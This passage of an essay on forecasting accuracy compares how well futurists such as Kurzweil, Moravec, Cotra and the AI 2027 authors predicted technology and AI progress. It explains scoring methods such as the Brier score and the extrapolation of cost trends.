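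Luu also objected to how Karnofsky used the volunteers' grades for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts. Of the volunteers' assessments, 12% were "true", but the share of forecasts that were true could differ, especially as volunteers could skip some forecasts. On a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, only 3 of the 105 forecasts had an average rating below 1.5, which would put the share of true forecasts at about 3%.

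A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, removed nine volunteers who had left large gaps and recalculated. Three forecasts still had an average below 1.5, but six had a median rating of "true", and "true" was the most common rating for 14. The reply argued that Luu's cut-off gives too much weight to a few dissenters. For example, if eight of ten volunteers rate a forecast true and the other two rate it false, the average is 1.8 and the forecast fails.

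The reply is more convincing on this point. Fourteen out of 105 is 13%, close to the figure that Luu rejected. The 34 volunteers also left fairly few gaps, making about 86% of all the assessments they could have made. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 do not look good on either figure.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Ranking these people from Caplan at the top to Kaku at the bottom would be a mistake because they answered different questions, some much easier than others. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the easy example of predicting that the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years. Luu noticed that even Kurzweil's few successes tended to be dull, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019.

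Hanson had asked for a baseline, a rival forecast of the same events, which would show how much skill the predictions needed. It could be a poll of educated people taken at the time, or a straight line drawn through the earlier data. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had a similar baseline in his studies of political experts. He asked questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he knew that random guessing would be right a third of the time. Asimov's prediction has no such chance rate, because nobody can list everything a telephone screen might have been used for in 2014.

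Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Luu refused to score Toffler's *Future Shock* because it was too vague, and left out Kaku's many statements that something "may" happen because they cannot turn out false. That is sensible when counting hits, but it means Kaku's 3% covers only the claims he made without hedging.

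The score also depends on how the grader divides up the predictions, as it did for Kurzweil. Dixon expected speech recognition to replace push-button telephone menus, make typing obsolete, make handwriting recognition irrelevant and force companies to redesign open-plan offices, and Luu counted these separately. Kaku made many predictions that assumed microprocessors would cost a tenth of a cent by 2020, and Luu combined them into one.

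Choosing futurists by fame may also bias the sample. Luu suggests that a good way to become a renowned futurist is to make hundreds of predictions and later mention only the successes. If so, a list of well-known futurists will include many people who made large numbers of bold claims, and their scores are weak evidence of how well a more careful person could have done.

### What a probability would add

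The most serious gap is that almost none of these forecasters said how confident they were. When they do, a grader can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability given to each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1.

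Suppose Anna and Ben each make ten predictions, and five of each person's come true. Anna was 90% sure of every prediction, so each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her score is the average, (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81)/10 = 0.41. Ben gave every prediction a 50% chance, so each one adds 0.25 whether or not it comes true, and his score is 0.25. Lower scores are better, and Ben's is lower because his confidence matched his 50% hit rate.

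By the same calculation, Kahn and Wiener's confidence may have badly hurt their score. If they gave all 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, they scored 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who answered "50%" to every item without reading the list would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

Ben is perfectly calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence matches how often he is right, but his forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which five events will happen. If Carla gives an 80% chance to the five that happen and 20% to the five that do not, her Brier score is 0.04. Brier scores can rank people only when they all forecast the same questions. As Muehlhauser notes, someone who forecasts the weather may score better than someone who forecasts rare disasters simply because the weather is easier to predict.

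### Grading by language model

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason so few people have a graded record. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer tested for Sage, a forecasting organisation, whether a language model could do the work. The model extracted 15 predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14. Ten of them matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb had.

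Seven out of ten is encouraging for a first attempt, but the test was small, and it was not fully independent because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. The model also found anywhere from 12 to 17 predictions, depending on the run, so it had the same trouble as human graders in deciding where one prediction ends and another begins. Spicer did not calculate Brier scores, which he considered inappropriate for texts like these.

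Karpathy (2025), in *HN Time Capsule*, used a language model on a much larger scale. He had GPT-5.1 compare 930 discussions from December 2015 on the technology forum Hacker News with what happened later, and grade the commenters on their foresight. This cost about $60. Karpathy had first tried the model on a single discussion and, as he wrote in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, was delighted with the analysis.

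His site has a "hall of fame" for the best commenters, but with so many people, some will be there by luck. Grading the same people on a later set of discussions would be a fairer test. Grading costs about six cents a discussion, so researchers could now afford to study ordinary commenters as well as people who became famous for their predictions.

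## How well trend extrapolation has forecast AI

Kurzweil's prediction about dictation depends on three claims: that computing will keep getting cheaper at its past rate, that computers will understand speech once computing is that cheap, and that people will then prefer speaking to typing. Only the first is trend extrapolation, and by 2009 it had held up much better than the other two. Forecasts of AI have the same structure, so a forecaster can extrapolate a trend correctly and still be wrong about what AI will do or how people will use it.

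### Extending a measured curve

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on new technologies replacing old ones. He argues that when a technology's progress slows, people have a reason to look for a replacement, and better computers help them design it. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, and the successive curves join into one long exponential. Computing, for example, moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a replacement will always arrive in time. Luu objects that Kurzweil fits curves to past data without studying the mechanisms behind them, and so cannot tell when a curve will bend.

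That objection is fair in principle, but blindly extending curves works better than it sounds. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. From each possible past year, they assumed that the average of the five most recent annual changes in cost would continue, then compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

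In their model, the cost changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and later shocks do not undo earlier ones. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, an error repeated every year of the forecast. With five past changes (m = 5), the expression equals 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. With 33 past changes, the expression for twenty years falls from 100 to about 32.

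The cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year over the 38 years in the data. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 150 in ten years. The model's typical error over ten years is a factor of about three, which is equivalent to getting the date wrong by a little over two years. The supercomputer Kurzweil forecast came about three years late, which is an ordinary error by this standard.

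The test somewhat favored extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, whose costs had not clearly fallen. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), added a possible mechanism, that costs fall with the total amount produced instead of with time, but this made the forecasts only slightly better. For costs, at least, Luu's objection seems to matter less than one would expect.

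### Why a brain's worth of computing does not date AGI

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast the growth of computing power almost perfectly but was wrong about when AI would match people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used the retina's processing to estimate that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010, and AI to match people at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but AGI did not arrive at that time.

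Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match that in 2023. Here even his projection of computing power was too optimistic. Graphics cards at about that price fell short by a factor of twenty or more at the precision normally used for AI.

In an essay written as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and his successors, Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need given that knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. AGI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing power meets the falling requirement, so a graph of the supply alone can't give the date. The brain's computing power can't be used as the requirement, he argues, because an AI will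 use computation very differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would date AGI to the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

The comparison with watts goes too far, because a shortage of computing power has held AI back. Yudkowsky lets his opponents make a better case, that such estimates still constrain what anyone should believe. If the best supercomputer could do only ten million operations a second, AGI would be unlikely. If a known method would work with enough computing power, the date when that much becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when AGI arrives.

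He replies that nobody knew the method would work. He suspected that the GPT design, the basis of OpenAI's language models, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a GPT-4. But he concedes that there is "some justice" in the complaint that he is inconsistent, since an estimate that tells us almost nothing cannot also show that AGI will come sooner than estimated. He ends up believing both that the method is worthless and that the dates it gave happened to be too late.

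### Cotra's forecast

The essay was aimed at a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She projected "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. She estimated the amount required by taking a weighted average of several guesses, which ranged from the computation needed to train a network comparable to one human brain to all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. She gave a 10% chance that training such an AI would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

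Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He used John Crox's comparison of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast hardware would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for about three quarters of that gap. The rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring the growing length of training runs.

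A trillionfold increase in effective compute, roughly what Alexander says the model required, takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet work directly towards it as they can towards a narrow benchmark. The halving time for frontier AI turned out to be about eight months, so she would have greatly underestimated the rate of progress even without this adjustment. She had also written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had called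 hard to graph, than on any other main part of the model.

A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found a related weakness, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI used computation about 300 times less efficiently than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of AI in 2020. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this, rather than presenting it as a correction.

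Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a change of method that would make the calculation irrelevant. One respondent to the review argued that the change had already happened. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, and GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations differed by a factor of about a hundred. The same respondent argued that averaging several guesses does not help if none of them has much to do with reality. Others answered that the gains from longer computation are limited because it soon costs more than hiring a person.

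The figures for algorithms explain most of Cotra's error but don't settle that argument. AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he could compare her date only with what people now expect. She gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so its arrival by then would not by itself prove her badly calibrated. Her date of 2052 now looks much too late, whereas Kurzweil's dates for products were mostly too early. Assuming that forecasters are always too optimistic would therefore not correct both errors, and Cotra's supports Yudkowsky's 2008 warning against concluding that progress is naturally slow.

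### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Their scenario follows AI from that year to superintelligence at the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. The scenario has the "burdensome details" that Yudkowsky warns about, and they knew this. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even when it is unlikely.

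One benefit of the AI 2027 scenario is that people can check its predictions early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Weighting all 15 quantitative predictions equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what the models can do. The higher mean also suggests that hardware was again the easiest part to predict. In July 2026, they raised their overall estimate of the pace from about 65% to about 75%.

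By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that reality was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario in one important respect, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated a lead of five months. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, so the five-month figure could easily change. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

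In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This was partly because he now thought AI was improving faster on a measure from METR, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. He thought this length doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which means it grows eightfold a year instead of about 4.5-fold. Farmer and Lafond's formula would lead one to expect revisions of this size with only a few years of data.

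He also reinterpreted the curve, cutting his estimate of the task length required for automated coding from three years to one. He could not have measured the right number, and Moravec had the same difficulty with his figure of 10^13 operations a second. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough, and they have added methods that use revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

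Other recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd, who had published figures for a simple continuation of the trend, was also too cautious. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

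Only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) came true, which seems to contradict this. But the site picks the most prominent public predictions, and three of the four failures were about AI taking over work by making radiologists obsolete, writing 90% of code, or joining the workforce as agents in 2025. These outcomes depend partly on employers' choices, which Kurzweil also found harder to predict than machines' capabilities.

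### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known remaining forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it and with people will not be able to tell which is which. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him $20,000 that this would not happen. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet.

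In June 2026, Rao reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models had convinced people they were human. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 shorter comparisons on tasks such as conversation and describing pictures, and found in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* that the gap between people and AI was closing. Neither result settles Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor, which requires much longer interviews, in which judges might easily detect a program that seems human for a few minutes. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total.

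Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that an AI had passed the Turing test, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he rejected one such claim that year. The Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still held to his forecast of 2029 in September 2026. His forecast looks likely to come true, since forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave it an 85% chance in 2025, before the latest results.

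In 2005 Kurzweil argued that brain scans and models of the brain were improving exponentially and would supply the software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, as the research group AI Impacts summarises it. Language models came from training on huge amounts of text instead, so if he wins his bet, it will not be for the reason he gave. He could still win because the bet depends only on whether a computer passes the Turing test, however it is built.

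Kurzweil's date for the singularity is harder to defend. He expects this profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, when he thinks new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds it unclear why the human-level machines he expects much earlier would not already have caused such a transformation. In about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him a similar question, which was why Moore's law would keep to its old pace once AIs were doing the research. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs was what would keep it on track.

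If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, it counts against that answer, because it suggests that AI can speed up progress beyond its earlier trend. It also weakens Hanson's argument from past trends against FOOM. But the estimate concerns AI development, not the price of chips, and even a doubled pace would be far slower than FOOM over weeks or hours.

### Yudkowsky's own record

Some of Yudkowsky's own forecasts have also been badly wrong. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to transcend human intelligence was 2020, and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He admits in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he also had a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" on it. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that errors like these were a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky about the risks of AI. Critics replied that Garfinkel had cherry-picked Yudkowsky's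 errors, some from when he was very young.

Yudkowsky's later record is mixed and hard to score. In 2021 he conceded that in his debate with Hanson he had put too little emphasis on how far AI systems might generalise without being adjusted for each new subject, and that systems such as GPT-3 had surprised him. Hanson, who had defended Cyc, had expected even less. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but companies have changed how they train and run them enough that his guess about the plain GPT design is still debatable. He was right to think 2050 too late, and Alexander credits him for this, but he gave no date of his own that anyone could grade.

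One of Yudkowsky's forecasts had a probability and a deadline. By early 2022 he had given an AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, had said 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard. This is the one success that AI Forecast Ledger lists.

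If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, he gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is only a modest shift. Both men still did badly on the question, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, because they thought the event would probably not happen.
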